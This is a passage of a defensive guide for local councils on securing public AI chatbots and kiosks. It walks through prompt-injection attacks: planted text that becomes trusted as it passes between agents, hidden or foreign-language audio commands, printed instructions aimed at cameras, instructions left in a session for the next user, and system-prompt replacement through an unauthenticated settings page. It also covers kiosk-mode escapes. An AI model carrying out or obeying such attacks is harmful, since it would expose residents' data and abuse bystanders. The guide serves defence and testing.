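On a separate set of tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. On this test, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would therefore have meant fewer completed tasks and no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's 0% rate as general immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks have beaten every frontier model in other tests. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

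The remaining 0.2% exposes a gap in CaMeL's protection between agents. In one demonstration, an agent read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. It reported its findings to a coordinating agent, which included a summary in its orders to a third agent. The third agent treated those orders as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the planted text became trusted when it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This stopped every attack in their test and reduced the two strongest models' task completion by less than one further percentage point. A council should ask about this gap if its chatbot will hand cases to another department's assistant.

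CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it would do little to stop the man from getting Maria's appointment details unless its security policies included the permission check. It is also more complex than most councils need. CaMeL has a model write a new program for each request because developers of a general assistant can't predict what people will ask. If a council's kiosk performs only five actions, its developers can write and test those five programs in advance.

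#### The Rule of Two

Seven months before the Instagram thefts became public, Meta had published a simpler guideline for AI agents, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

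An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable validation. An assistant that takes requests from strangers and resets passwords has all three, so it depended on the address check, which failed. Meta's guideline was sound, but somebody still had to make sure that the check worked.

The rule is a quick way to question a supplier's proposal. A public chatbot always processes untrustworthy input, so it can have only one of the other two properties without further safeguards. A kiosk that only reads appointments appears to stay within this limit, but letting it cancel them too would exceed it.

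That reading is too generous, however, because when the visitor is the attacker, showing Maria's appointment on the screen already leaks it to the outside world. Read strictly, the rule puts every public chatbot that displays personal records in the group that needs validation. The rule also scores an agent that can read one record the same as an agent that can read 20,000, although the second is far more dangerous.

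### Governments whose assistants already act

Ukraine, South Korea and Abu Dhabi already run assistants that act on citizens' requests, while the UK's equivalents are still plans and experiments.

Governments' public announcements describe these services in much more detail than the checks on them. Ukraine's Diia.AI requires a login before the first message, which gives the software a user identity that the conversation can't alter. Neither that requirement nor Abu Dhabi's count of completed cases shows whether the records system applies the user's rights to each request, or whether a fixed confirmation screen appears before a payment. Governments could publish both facts without helping attackers, since neither safeguard depends on secrecy.

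GOV.UK Chat's login does not require proof of identity. It shows only that the same account holder has returned, not who that person is, so it would not be enough for changing the address on a driving licence. GDS would have to ask for stronger proof when a user goes from asking the chatbot questions to asking it to act.

The proof of identity a chatbot requires should depend on what an impostor could do with the request. Paying a resident's fine benefits the resident. A residence certificate is fairly safe if it goes only to the owner's account, but much less so if the chatbot will send it to an address given in the conversation. A change of address is probably the most dangerous of the three requests, though it looks the most routine, because later letters, some containing security codes, will go to the impostor. Sending a notice to the old address and delaying the change for several days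 would give the real resident time to object.

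## What changes when the chatbot stands in a public place?

Identity checks in the records system don't protect the terminal itself. A visitor standing at it can attack its computer, or use its microphone, screen and loudspeaker to affect other people in the room. Attacks on the computers in public terminals long predate language models, so most documented cases come from places like bike-rental stands and hotel lobbies. Using a terminal to affect other people is a newer problem, and the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments.

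### Getting out of kiosk mode

Most public terminals are ordinary PCs with touch screens. Kiosk mode shows only one application, but the usual help pages, print menus and on-screen keyboard are still there behind it. A visitor who can open one of them can often use it to reach the rest of the machine.

For a 2016 study, researchers at the security company Kaspersky examined bike-rental terminals, cinema ticket machines, airport computers and taxi screens. Most terminals had no reliable way to stop users from leaving kiosk mode, according to Securelist's *Fooling the 'Smart City'*. On one bike-rental terminal, links in the small print under a map opened an ordinary browser window. The operating system was running with administrator rights, so a visitor who reached the browser could install software, copy renters' names and phone numbers, or add a fake payment form. The administrator password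 probably also worked on other terminals of the same type.

One terminal in a government office printed payment slips. Each time it printed one, the standard print window appeared for several seconds, long enough for someone to reach the control panel from it. Denis Makrushin of Kaspersky told TechMoran (2016) that attacks on such terminals could range "from simple hooliganism, to sophisticated intrusion" into the owner's network.

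The study is ten years old, and a council's supplier may not have made the same mistakes, but the weakness persists. Dark Reading's *Hotel Check-in Kiosks Expose Guest Data, Room Keys* reports that in March 2024 Martin Schobert of the security company Pentagrid found he could exit kiosk mode on a hotel check-in terminal made by Ariane Systems, whose kiosks are used in more than 3,000 hotels. According to RH-ISAC's *Ariane Check-In Terminals Used by Thousands Vulnerable to Info Leak*, Pentagrid came across the flaw at a hotel where its researchers were staying. Unexpected input in the guest-search box gave access to Windows, and from there to reservations and invoices stored on the terminal. The terminal could also write room keys, so an attacker might have made one for somebody else's room. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 6.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2024-37364*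 (2024).

According to Hackread's *Guest Beware*, the attack worked only while the terminal was in self-service mode, which hotels typically switch on at certain times. Pentagrid also found a flaw in Ibis Budget check-in terminals that could have let a thief into guests' rooms. Those terminals were most likely to be in self-service mode at night, according to SecurityWeek. A town hall whose foyer stays open after the front desk closes has the same exposure, which it can remove by switching the kiosk off when the staff go home.

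More recent cases are less clear. LevelBlue, another security company, described an envelope-stuffing machine that ran Windows under an administrator account, as the bike terminals had. NVD's *CVE-2025-61792*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed, and the person who reported it saw the escape only sporadically. In February 2026, two flaws in a product called FlexCity/Kiosk became public. One allowed access to a critical function without a login, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-14349* (2026), and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1618* (2026) rates the other 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Neither entry identifies the buildings that use the product, and its name alone does not show that a city hall was exposed.

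Public reports of escapes in government buildings since 2016 are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that escapes are rare, because outsiders need permission to test a council's kiosk, and a council that finds a flaw has little reason to announce it.

Securelist recommends five measures:

- remove every function that could call up the operating system's menus, including links to outside sites;
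- run the application in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits what it can reach;
- keep valuable data on a server instead of the terminal;
- use an ordinary user account without administrator rights;
- give each terminal its own account and password.

The last three measures help even if a visitor finds a way out that nobody predicted. At the Ariane terminal, a visitor could have stolen far less if the invoices had been stored elsewhere.

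### Links and print jobs that the model writes

A scripted kiosk has a fixed set of screens, so a tester can try every control before launch. A language model writes new text for every visitor. If the software turns web addresses in replies into live links, a visitor can ask for a link and tap it, which may open the same kind of browser window as the links under the bike-rental map. Generated files pose a similar problem because they may open in a separate program with its own menus.

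The safest approach is to display the reply as plain text. Ordinary code can show the source page as a stored copy inside the application, with its links disabled. It can also generate a QR code for residents who want the page on their phone, but only from the list of indexed pages. A QR code built from the model's words could appear under the council's logo and send people to a fraudster's site.

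To print a checklist, the model supplies the words, and ordinary code puts them into a fixed template and sends it straight to the printer without opening a print window. A limit of two or three pages stops a prankster from printing an extremely long checklist.

### What people did with an open browser

In 2016 New York had 400 LinkNYC kiosks on its pavements, with free Wi-Fi, phone calls and a tablet for browsing the web. DNAinfo (2016) reported that people soon complained about some users hogging the tablets, blocking the pavement and watching pornography. A filter was supposed to block inappropriate content but evidently let some through, according to WABC's *City pulls plug on internet browser in LinkNYC tablets after porn complaints* (2016).

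On 14 September 2016 the operator announced that it would disable the browser. Fortune (2016) reported that the kiosks kept maps and Wi-Fi. CBS News' *Web Browsing Removed From LinkNYC Kiosks Amid Concerns* reported that the operator made the change on a few test kiosks before the rest of the network. The city declined to tell amNewYork whether the removal was permanent, and suggested that people use library computers instead.

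The tablets in these reports offered the open web, and people used it without hacking anything, sometimes for hours. A chatbot that will discuss any subject is more like that browser than a map, and a visitor could occupy it all afternoon with sexual stories or homework. The problem should be smaller in a lobby than on a pavement, because a lobby has closing times and staff nearby, but topic and session limits are still worthwhile.

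Removing the browser hurt the people with the fewest alternatives. Anyone with a phone could still use the free Wi-Fi, but people who relied on the tablet had to go elsewhere. A politician in the Bronx had earlier called for time limits, which would have let these people keep some access. Where people without internet at home depend on a council kiosk, limiting each person's time only when others are waiting seems fairer than removing a function.

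### Ports, casing and attached devices

The casing protects the ports, which matter because a computer tends to trust whatever somebody plugs into it. The Dutch telecoms company KPN tests public terminals for its customers. Its *Hard to resist* lists USB ports and barcode scanners among the possible ways in, and warns that an attacker can use a terminal to reach the network behind it. It does not say how often KPN's testers succeeded.

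The casing should have a lock, but an engineer may forget to close it, so the supplier should also disable unused ports in the terminal's settings.

Many barcode scanners act as keyboards, passing on what they read as if somebody had typed it, which is easy to overlook. If the example kiosk gained one for reading appointment letters, the software should discard anything from it except an eight-character code. The kiosk's document scanner poses a different problem because the text of scanned pages goes to the language model.

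A visitor may also forget a printout in the printer tray, and the terminal may keep the scanned page or the print job on its disk. Staff can check the tray, and the software can delete the files when the session ends.

### A settings page without a password

Suppliers usually manage kiosks over a network, and that connection can defeat every safeguard in the conversation. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, tested a small talking robot called Reachy Mini Lite, which gets its replies from a hosted language model. They first typed 11 prompt injections of five kinds, and the model resisted them all. (With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 24%, by the same calculation as for GOV.UK Chat's 508.)

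The researchers then attacked the robot's settings page instead of its model. The owner uses this page to change the robot's personality, and the PC that controls the robot serves it to any browser on the same network. The page had no login. From another device, the researchers replaced the robot's system prompt in under two seconds, and the robot began answering in Spanish. The new instructions remained in place after a restart.

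The robot was a consumer product on the researchers' own network, so the result doesn't show that council kiosks have the same flaw. But the flaw may be common in applications built with similar tools. The researchers surveyed 59 public code repositories and found 11 genuine applications whose source they could check. Ten lacked a login in the same way, though the researchers warn that this doesn't measure how common the flaw is in commercial products.

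In a town hall, the danger depends on which network the kiosk uses. If it shares the visitors' Wi-Fi, anybody in the lobby with a phone could try the attack that Akingbola and colleagues ran from a second device. Some Wi-Fi equipment stops connected devices from contacting one another, which would have blocked that attack, but the researchers found no such protection on the ordinary home router they used. The kiosk should be on its own network, and its settings page should accept connections only from named staff or supplier accounts. After the Ariane case, RH-ISAC similarly advised hotels to isolate the terminals from the hotel network and other critical systems. A council officer can do a first check in five minutes by joining the visitors' Wi-Fi and trying to open the kiosk's address in a browser.

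The supplier's response to a reported flaw matters too. A queue-ticket kiosk flaw made public in September 2025 was hard to exploit and rated only 3.1 out of 10 for severity. But the maker never answered the person who reported it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10252* (2025). A council with that kiosk had no way of knowing when a fix would come.

Remote access also has a protective use. The robot café's ordering screen described in *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) can be turned off remotely, and a council needs to be able to do the same if its kiosk produces insults at the weekend.

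### Voices from the queue

Some visitors will try to misdirect a kiosk's chatbot by speaking to it. In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) asked 21 students to talk a small robot out of its rules in an imagined home. The students used five techniques, including insults and appeals to pity. These are spoken equivalents of typed injection, and the kiosk can handle both the same way once it has converted the speech to text.

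Speech from a third party is a new problem, because a bystander could speak, or play a recording from a phone, while someone else is asking a question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Piggybacking on Perception* by mixing instructions into a user's speech. Some instructions were at frequencies people can't hear, some sounded like noise, and others were in a foreign language or a dialect. The researchers played them to 11 models that process sound directly, in a simulated environment where the models could call tools.

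The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro (69%) and least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (27%). Flash-Lite's low figure is weak evidence that it is more secure, because it completed only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack. The attacks also reduced the share of genuine requests completed across all the models from 76% to 25%.

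In physical tests at half a metre, average success fell from 69% with the loudspeaker straight in front of the device to 28% with it at a right angle. Foreign-language instructions worked in 10 of 12 trials at distances of two to five metres, roughly as far as the back of a short queue. In tests with 20 volunteers and a smartphone, people often noticed the foreign or dialect speech but did not understand it. Such speech would probably stand out less in a lobby where visitors speak a dozen languages.

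The inaudible attacks need an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, so they are unlikely in a town hall. A phone playing a sentence in another language is much more plausible.

Liu and colleagues also built a defence. It separates the voices in a recording, compares the speakers, and blocks the request if a second speaker says something meaningful. This reduced the success of foreign-language attacks from 72% to 29%. The false alarm rate depended on the surroundings:

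| Background noise | False alarms in 200 honest requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public station | 0 | 0% |
| Street traffic | 1 | 0.5% |
| Bus | 2 | 1% |
| Park | 3 | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 28 | 14% |
| Small meeting with several people talking | 70 | 35% |

A town-hall kiosk will often resemble the last two rows more than the station. Visitors bring relatives to interpret, and parents break off mid-sentence to answer their children. A defence that treats any additional speaker as an attacker would refuse a father whose daughter is translating for him.

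Cheaper measures suit a lobby better. The microphone can stay off until the visitor taps a button, and a directional microphone picks up less sound from the sides. The screen should show the transcribed question before the chatbot acts on it, so that visitors can notice any words they didn't say. The fixed lookup form limits the damage further, because a bystander's voice can't enter a code the visitor must type.

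Liu and colleagues' success rates don't apply directly to the example kiosk, which uses separate software to turn speech into text before the model sees it. That software might drop the second voice or mix both voices into one question, and the only way to find out is to test it in the lobby. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) is even less relevant because it assumes an attacker who can alter the audio data itself, for example as a participant in an online meeting. That assumption fits a web chatbot that accepts recordings better than it fits a public kiosk.

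### Text in front of the camera

The example kiosk has no camera, but some avatars and robots do, and a model that processes images can read any words they contain. Somebody could hold up a sheet of paper with instructions on it, or leave them on a sticker on the opposite wall. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed short printed instructions in real rooms, took more than 200 photos with smart glasses, and gave the photos to 12 models.

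Distance mattered most. One large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed the printed text 67% of the time at one metre and 29% at two and a half metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero over the same distances. Dim light and a slanted view made less difference.

Two of the attacks would be particularly unpleasant in a lobby. The first, an instruction to use an offensive word, worked on four of the 12 models, at most 35% of the time. The second, an instruction to describe a person negatively, worked on five models and succeeded in 92% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash. An avatar that greets visitors by commenting on their appearance could therefore insult someone before they speak. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photos for each task, so small differences between models mean little.

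Li and colleagues reduced these rates with software that finds text in the image, scores how much it looks like an instruction and blurs the suspicious parts. With this defence, the offensive-word attack worked on none of the models, and the attack meant to produce a negative description of a person succeeded at most 12% of the time. The attacks were not designed to get around the blurring.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods often worked only for one task or model and worked poorly under varied physical conditions. A kiosk is an easier target than smart glasses because its camera and lighting stay the same and an attacker can return another day to try again. But a kiosk hardly ever needs the language model to see the room. If a camera only has to detect that somebody has arrived, ordinary software can report the arrival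 to the model without sending an image, which prevents this kind of attack entirely.

These sound and image experiments used smartphones, smart glasses, a robot in an imagined home and simulated environments. None used a public terminal, and published tests on a real kiosk are hard to find.

### Replies that other people hear

The example council accepted the risk of occasional rude replies partly because they would appear only on one visitor's screen. That assumption does not hold for a kiosk with a loudspeaker or a life-sized avatar. If a prankster gets the kiosk to say something racist aloud, people who did not choose to take part will also hear it, such as a family waiting behind him or a receptionist, who may hear it several times a day.

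Spoken replies need a stricter check than displayed ones, because nobody can take back a sentence once people have heard it. The software should finish the output check before it starts speaking. Staff need a button at the front desk that silences the kiosk at once. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, the system can interrupt the robot's speech to warn someone who reaches into its workspace, so stopping mid-sentence is feasible.

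The simplest measure is to keep the loudspeaker off unless a visitor asks for speech, and to offer a handset or headphones to people who need to listen. This also helps with privacy, because a blind resident can exercise her right to hear when her appointment is without the rest of the queue overhearing.

Spoken questions are harder to keep private. A visitor may not realise how far her voice carries until she has asked about her rent arrears. The council can set the kiosk to prompt people to type anything personal, and can turn the screen away from the queue. People who can't type still need the option of talking to a member of staff in a private room.

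### One visitor after another

People forget to end sessions on shared devices. The law firm Reed Smith gives the example of hotel guests who stay logged in to Netflix on the room's television, and says the hotel needs to make sure they log off. If someone leaves a kiosk session open, the next visitor may see their private conversation, such as one about a divorce.

People can also leave text behind deliberately. A teenager might ask for a notice announcing that all parking is free today and leave the reply on the screen. Or he might tell the chatbot to answer every later question with an insult. His instruction stays in the session's memory and works like an indirect injection against later users, so a pensioner who asks about her bus pass gets an insult.

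Unlike most forms of prompt injection, instructions that one user leaves in the conversation for the next can be blocked completely. When a session ends, ordinary code discards the whole conversation and starts the next session with only the system prompt. Returning to the welcome screen is not enough if the old text stays in memory. The reset should also clear half-typed questions, words saved by the on-screen keyboard, scanned pages, and any login, and restore the default volume and language settings.

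The fix stops working if the chatbot keeps memories between sessions. Designers of public robots are interested in such memory because returning customers like to be recognised. But Akingbola and colleagues found that their robot's long-term memory did not enforce its own restrictions on what it stored. A council kiosk with no logins can't tell one visitor's memories from another's, so it shouldn't keep any.

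### How quickly should the kiosk reset?

The software often can't detect when a visitor has left, because a visitor who is still reading may not touch the screen either. The usual solution is a timeout, and the café's ordering screen returns to its first page after 30 to 60 seconds without activity. That may be long enough for someone choosing a coffee, but council guidance takes longer to read, so the same timeout could reset the screen while a visitor is still reading.

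Suppose that the example kiosk's 200 daily visitors arrive at random over eight hours, or one every 144 seconds on average, and that 20 of them leave without pressing "Finish". The chance that the next person arrives before a timeout of *T* seconds is

1 − e<sup>−*T*/144</sup>

Suppose also that a fluent reader manages 240 words a minute, and somebody reading in a second language manages 80.

| Timeout | Open sessions the next visitor finds, per day | Longest answer a fluent reader can finish | Longest answer a slow reader can finish |
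|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 | 120 words | 40 words |
| 60 seconds | 7 | 240 words | 80 words |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 480 words | 160 words |
| 3 minutes | 14 | 720 words | 240 words |

No timeout in the table works for everyone. At 30 seconds, a slow reader loses almost any useful answer halfway through, and four people a day still leave their conversation open to a stranger. Even the shortest timeout fails when there is a queue, because the next person steps up within seconds.

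The kiosk's timeout should depend on how sensitive the information on the screen is. An answer about bin collections can safely stay up for three minutes, while appointment details should disappear after perhaps 20 seconds and return only if the visitor enters the code again. A large "I'm still reading" button should appear well before the kiosk resets. The time the chatbot spends writing its answer shouldn't count as inactivity, and scrolling should restart the timer.

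People who speak slowly need similar care. Speech software often treats a pause as the end of a question, which cuts off someone with a stammer or someone searching for an English word. If the visitor taps once to start and once to finish, the kiosk doesn't have to use pauses to detect the end of the question.

A simple distance sensor can work better than a timer because it detects when nobody is in front of the screen. The kiosk can then reset a few seconds after a visitor leaves and otherwise let people take their time. The sensor won't detect a quick change of visitor in a busy queue, and the installer has to make sure that it detects a wheelchair user as reliably as someone standing.

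A camera could detect a change of visitor by comparing faces, but then the council would be analysing the face of everyone who asks about a debt or a divorce. An attacker who got out of kiosk mode might also be able to use the camera. On the taxi screens that Kaspersky examined, such an escape gave access to the built-in camera, and an attacker could have filmed passengers remotely. The camera isn't worth these risks, because a "Finish" button and a distance sensor would already prevent most of the few exposed conversations a day. If the council wants to know who broke the screen, a security camera in the lobby can show it without being connected to the kiosk.

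## Which protective measures should an operator adopt, and in what order?

An operator should first choose the least capable service that meets the need, then restrict the data and functions it can reach, then add guardrails, and finally monitor what still goes wrong. The kiosk's incident estimate supports this order, since a limit of one record per session almost eliminated the expected harm from a large breach, whereas a filter that halved the attack success rate only halved that harm. This order also reduces maintenance, because a function that the council never installed needs none, while somebody has to retest a filter whenever the model changes.

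This is the order in which to decide on and budget for the measures. Any chatbot still needs a log, a spending cap and an off switch on its first day, wherever they come in the order.

### Does the service need a language model?

In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) advises public bodies to ask whether a solution without generative AI would work as well, and to avoid language-model chatbots on public websites unless the risk of direct prompt injection is acceptable for that use. It rates the likelihood of such an attack as high. The impact is low if one user sees an irrelevant reply, but high if someone is harmed, for example by following a link to a fraudulent payment site.

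An operator has good reason to consider a static page or a clerk instead of a chatbot. Users can't manipulate a static page through conversation, and an editor's correction reaches every reader. A clerk can notice that a visitor is asking the wrong question. Using a chatbot also doesn't reduce the operator's responsibility. UNC School of Government cites the Air Canada ruling, which held the airline just as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for its ordinary web pages. The School adds that an employee who kept giving incorrect, harmful or biased answers would probably lose their job.

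But a page helps only people who can find and understand it, and a clerk is unavailable after five and may not speak Vietnamese. Siheung's kiosk converses in five languages, and the Yongsan device reads letters to people with poor sight. It is hard to find published measurements of whether such people get better answers from a chatbot, so an operator has to estimate this itself.

Take 100 residents who struggle with official pages. Suppose that 60 of them get the right answer from a static page, 39 give up and one acts on a misunderstanding. Suppose that with a chatbot, 85 get the right answer, 5 give up and 10 act on a wrong one. If a wrong answer does *w* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the chatbot is better when

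85 − 10*w* > 60 − *w*

which means *w* must be below about 2.8. The numbers are invented, but they show why the choice depends on the subject. Somebody who puts the bin out on the wrong day loses little, so *w* is probably around 1 and the chatbot wins. A wrong immigration deadline could easily be 20 times as harmful as the right one is helpful, and there the council should use a fixed reply and a clerk.

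If a language model seems worthwhile, the Western Australian Government's *Reference Architecture* (2026) recommends starting with the least integrated version that can test whether the service works. Its simplest version has no retrieval, no tools and no way to write to other systems. Adding memory or the ability to act triggers a new risk assessment.

### The measures, by capability level

Each level needs the measures for the levels below it as well. The posts are those in the kiosk's threat table.

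| Needed from | Measure | Threat reduced | Cost or side effect | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Owner and review date for every answer or page | Wrong answers | Editors' time | Web editor |
| Level 1 (kiosks) | Kiosk mode, locked casing, separate network | Access to the council's network | Slower repairs | Supplier, with checks by the IT security officer |
| Level 1 (kiosks) | Clearing each session | Exposure to the next visitor | Slow readers may lose their place | Supplier |
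| Level 2 | Index of approved pages only | Planted text | Some questions go unanswered | Web editor |
| Level 2 | Limits on rate, length and spending | Floods, free essays, gradual escalation | Interrupts some long honest conversations | Digital services manager |
| Level 2 | Topic limit and output check | Rude or off-topic replies | Delay; some honest questions refused | Supplier, with tests by the digital services manager |
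| Level 2 | Log, weekly reading and alerts | Unnoticed faults, fake screenshots | The log itself holds personal data | Digital services manager |
| Level 2 | Off switch with scripted fallback | Any failure in progress | Poorer service while the model is off | Front-desk manager |
| Level 2 | Retesting after changes | Faults that an update introduces | About a day each time | Digital services manager |
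| Level 3 | Fixed fields for scanned text | Instructions planted in letters | Loses detail | Supplier |
| Level 4 | Permission checks outside the model | Exposure of other people's records | Excludes people without a code or login | Appointments manager |
| Level 4 | Confirmation screen; staff approval for risky changes | Unwanted or fraudulent changes | Slower; staff time | Appointments manager |

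CivAI's *AI in Local Government*, written with the National League of Cities, cites an IBM finding that 97% of AI-related security incidents involved systems without proper limits on access. This finding is weak evidence for the order above, because most systems that had no incident may also have lacked such limits.

A small authority should add up the hours of upkeep before it buys anything. At a guess, a level 2 kiosk needs an hour a week for the index, 50 minutes a week for reading logs, four seven-hour retests a year, and a 15-minute drill of the off switch every month. That comes to about 126 hours a year, or 17 working days. An authority that can't spare the time should stay at level 1, because a chatbot that nobody checks will get worse without anyone noticing.

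### Limits on rate, length and spending

The UK Government's *AI Insights*, guidance on prompt risks updated in March 2026, describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker uses up so many tokens that the service becomes unaffordable or unavailable. Long conversations are a cheap way to do this because the software resends the whole conversation with each new question. If every exchange adds the same amount of text, the model reads one unit for the first question, two for the second and so on. For *n* questions, the total is

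*n*(*n* + 1)/2

A conversation of 50 questions costs 85 times as much as one of five (1,275 units versus 15), although some suppliers discount repeated text, which reduces the difference. Limiting each conversation to 15 questions keeps the cost down and also interrupts gradual escalation. Visitors who reach the limit can print the answers and start a new, empty conversation.

The kiosk's 200 daily visitors ask about 500 questions, which cost £10 a day at 2p each. Somebody who asked a question every 15 seconds for eight hours would cost £38, so a physical kiosk needs only a modest daily cap.

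The web version is much more exposed. At the rate of the Education Department case, 200,000 requests in a day, an AI agent would use up a daily cap of £100 in 36 minutes and leave nothing for residents. The operator therefore also needs a limit per connection. At 30 questions an hour, one internet address could spend at most £14.40 a day. However, everyone in a public library may share an address and therefore the same limit, and an attacker with many addresses can get round it. Separate budgets for the web version and the kiosk at least prevent heavy online traffic from using up the kiosk's budget.

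### Logs that don't hoard

Governments give conflicting advice on logging. The UK Government's playbook recommends logging every prompt, auditing the logs for prompt injection and blocking the users responsible. The Western Australian Government advises agencies not to log sensitive prompts or replies without a specific justification and protection. Blocking users is impractical at an anonymous kiosk.

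A reasonable compromise is a complete log with a short life. For each exchange it should hold:

- the time, the terminal and a random session number;
- the versions of the model, system prompt and index;
- the question, after pattern-matching code has removed phone and card numbers;
- the pages that the software retrieved;
- the exact reply on the screen, and any draft that a guardrail blocked;
- every function that the model requested.

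The log doesn't need to include voice recordings, scanned pages, or appointment codes and details. Ninety days is probably long enough to investigate most complaints, after which the software can delete the text and keep only the counts. GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's conversations for 12 months, which helps with late disputes but exposes more people if somebody steals the log.

A council that wants to check screenshots for longer can store a short code for each displayed sentence, computed from the text with a secret key. The same sentence always produces the same code, so staff can check a screenshot's wording against the stored codes without keeping the conversation. A cropped sentence won't match, though, and the codes may still count as personal data.

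American councils have another reason to store little data. CivAI warns that conversations with AI tools may be subject to public records requests, and a resident who typed in details of her debts would not expect a neighbour to be able to request them.

Somebody also has to read the kiosk's log, choosing sessions at random from the whole log rather than from flagged ones. If 1% of sessions go wrong, an officer who reads 50 a week has a 39% chance of finding at least one bad session in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks.

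### Alerts that somebody will answer

Since most individual filter alarms are false, it makes more sense to alert staff when the daily count is unusually high. If a kiosk's filter normally blocks four messages a day and blocks occur independently, ten or more will occur by chance on about two working days a year. An alert at ten is therefore rare enough for staff to take seriously, and it would catch a surge caused by, for example, pupils at a local school sharing a phrase that the filter blocks.

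Some single events should also trigger an alert: a request for a function the model shouldn't have, an unscheduled change to the system prompt, or half the day's budget spent by 10 a.m. Each alert needs a named recipient and an instruction such as "turn off the model and ring the supplier". If nobody is on duty at weekends, the software should switch to the fallback automatically.

### An off switch with something behind it

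Front-desk staff should be able to turn off the language model without calling the supplier or asking permission. They will hesitate if the only alternative is a blank screen, so the kiosk needs a fallback, such as a level 1 menu with the 30 most common questions, the opening hours and directions to the desk. The fallback should run on the terminal itself so it also works when the network or the model's host fails.

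With separate switches for the loudspeaker, each function and the model, staff can turn off only the faulty part and keep the rest running, as Meta did with its account recovery tool.

Some suppliers offer to switch automatically to another company's model during an outage. The Western Australian Government prefers falling back to people over silently switching models, because models behave differently and the operator has to evaluate the replacement first. Its advice is sound for a council, because the results of its safety tests would not apply to the substitute.

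Staff should test the model's off switch every month. After an incident, they need to find out what went wrong and restore a version that worked, including its system prompt and index, before turning the model back on.

### Retesting after every change

The UK Government warns in its guidance on prompt risks that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version to another. A new system prompt can also break things, as can a new guardrail setting. The council should keep a fixed set of tests and run all of them after each change:

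- 100 common questions with approved answers, including some that the website can't answer;
- the questions about abuse, drugs and immigration that the council wrote before launch;
- 50 to 100 attempts at misuse, some of them spread over several messages;
- attempts to open another person's record.

In the last group, a single successful attempt to exceed those permissions should stop the release, because ordinary code enforces them. The other groups need judgement because the model's wording varies, and the UNC School of Government suggests asking the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. With 100 questions, a fall from 90 acceptable answers to 85 could easily be chance, so staff learn more from comparing old and new answers question by question than from the total.

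A supplier can change a hosted model without any action by the council. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* recommends "version pinning", which means fixing the service to one named version of the model. Pinning prevents unexpected changes until the supplier retires that version, so the council needs to know the retirement date and have time to test the successor. A short automatic test every night would reveal an unannounced change.

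### Fault reports and embarrassing screenshots

A "Report this answer" button should attach the session number to the report, so that visitors don't have to explain what happened. Printed answers should carry the same number. If a resident later reports being told that she needed no permit, she and the council can then find the same reply. People who discover security flaws need a separate published address and someone who answers their messages, which the maker of the queue-ticket kiosk did not do.

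When a screenshot appears in the press, the communications officer can say at once that the council is checking the kiosk's log and will respond by a stated time. The council can draft the second reply in advance for each likely finding:

- *The answer is genuine and wrong.* "The kiosk gave this answer. It is wrong, and the correct rule is as follows. Anyone who relied on it can ring this number."
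- *A visitor coaxed it out.* "The kiosk displayed these words after a visitor repeatedly asked it to be offensive. It should still have refused, and we are correcting it."
- *A complete log has no such reply.* "We have checked every reply that the kiosk displayed that day, and this is not one of them."
- *The log is incomplete or deleted.* "We can't confirm whether the kiosk displayed this."

The council should describe how the reply came about without publishing the visitor's conversation, which may identify them.

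### What official guidance asks for, and what binds

None of the main guidance documents legally binds a council that wants to run a chatbot.

| Document | Status | Useful requests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook, February 2025 | Guidance | Consider non-AI options; give users a way to report problems | When the risk of prompt injection is "acceptable" |
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, January 2025 | Voluntary | Due diligence on suppliers; incident plan; testing before launch | Pass marks and deadlines |
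| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | European standard, not tied to a law | Nearly the same as the UK code | The same |
| Western Australia's reference architecture, July 2026 | Proposed and informative | Quotas, stop switch, tested exit from the supplier | The size of the quotas |
| Center for Internet Security report, March 2026 | Recommendations | Least access; human approval; inventory of connections | How to apply them to a public chatbot |

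Two of these use the word "shall", but following them is voluntary. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines "shall" as a requirement of a voluntary code. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a national standard, but adoption doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. In Estonia, for example, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no associated directive or regulation. A council can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

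The playbook is also guidance, although some of its "musts" restate legal duties, such as those in data protection and equality law. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. The UK Government encourages councils to do the same but doesn't require it.

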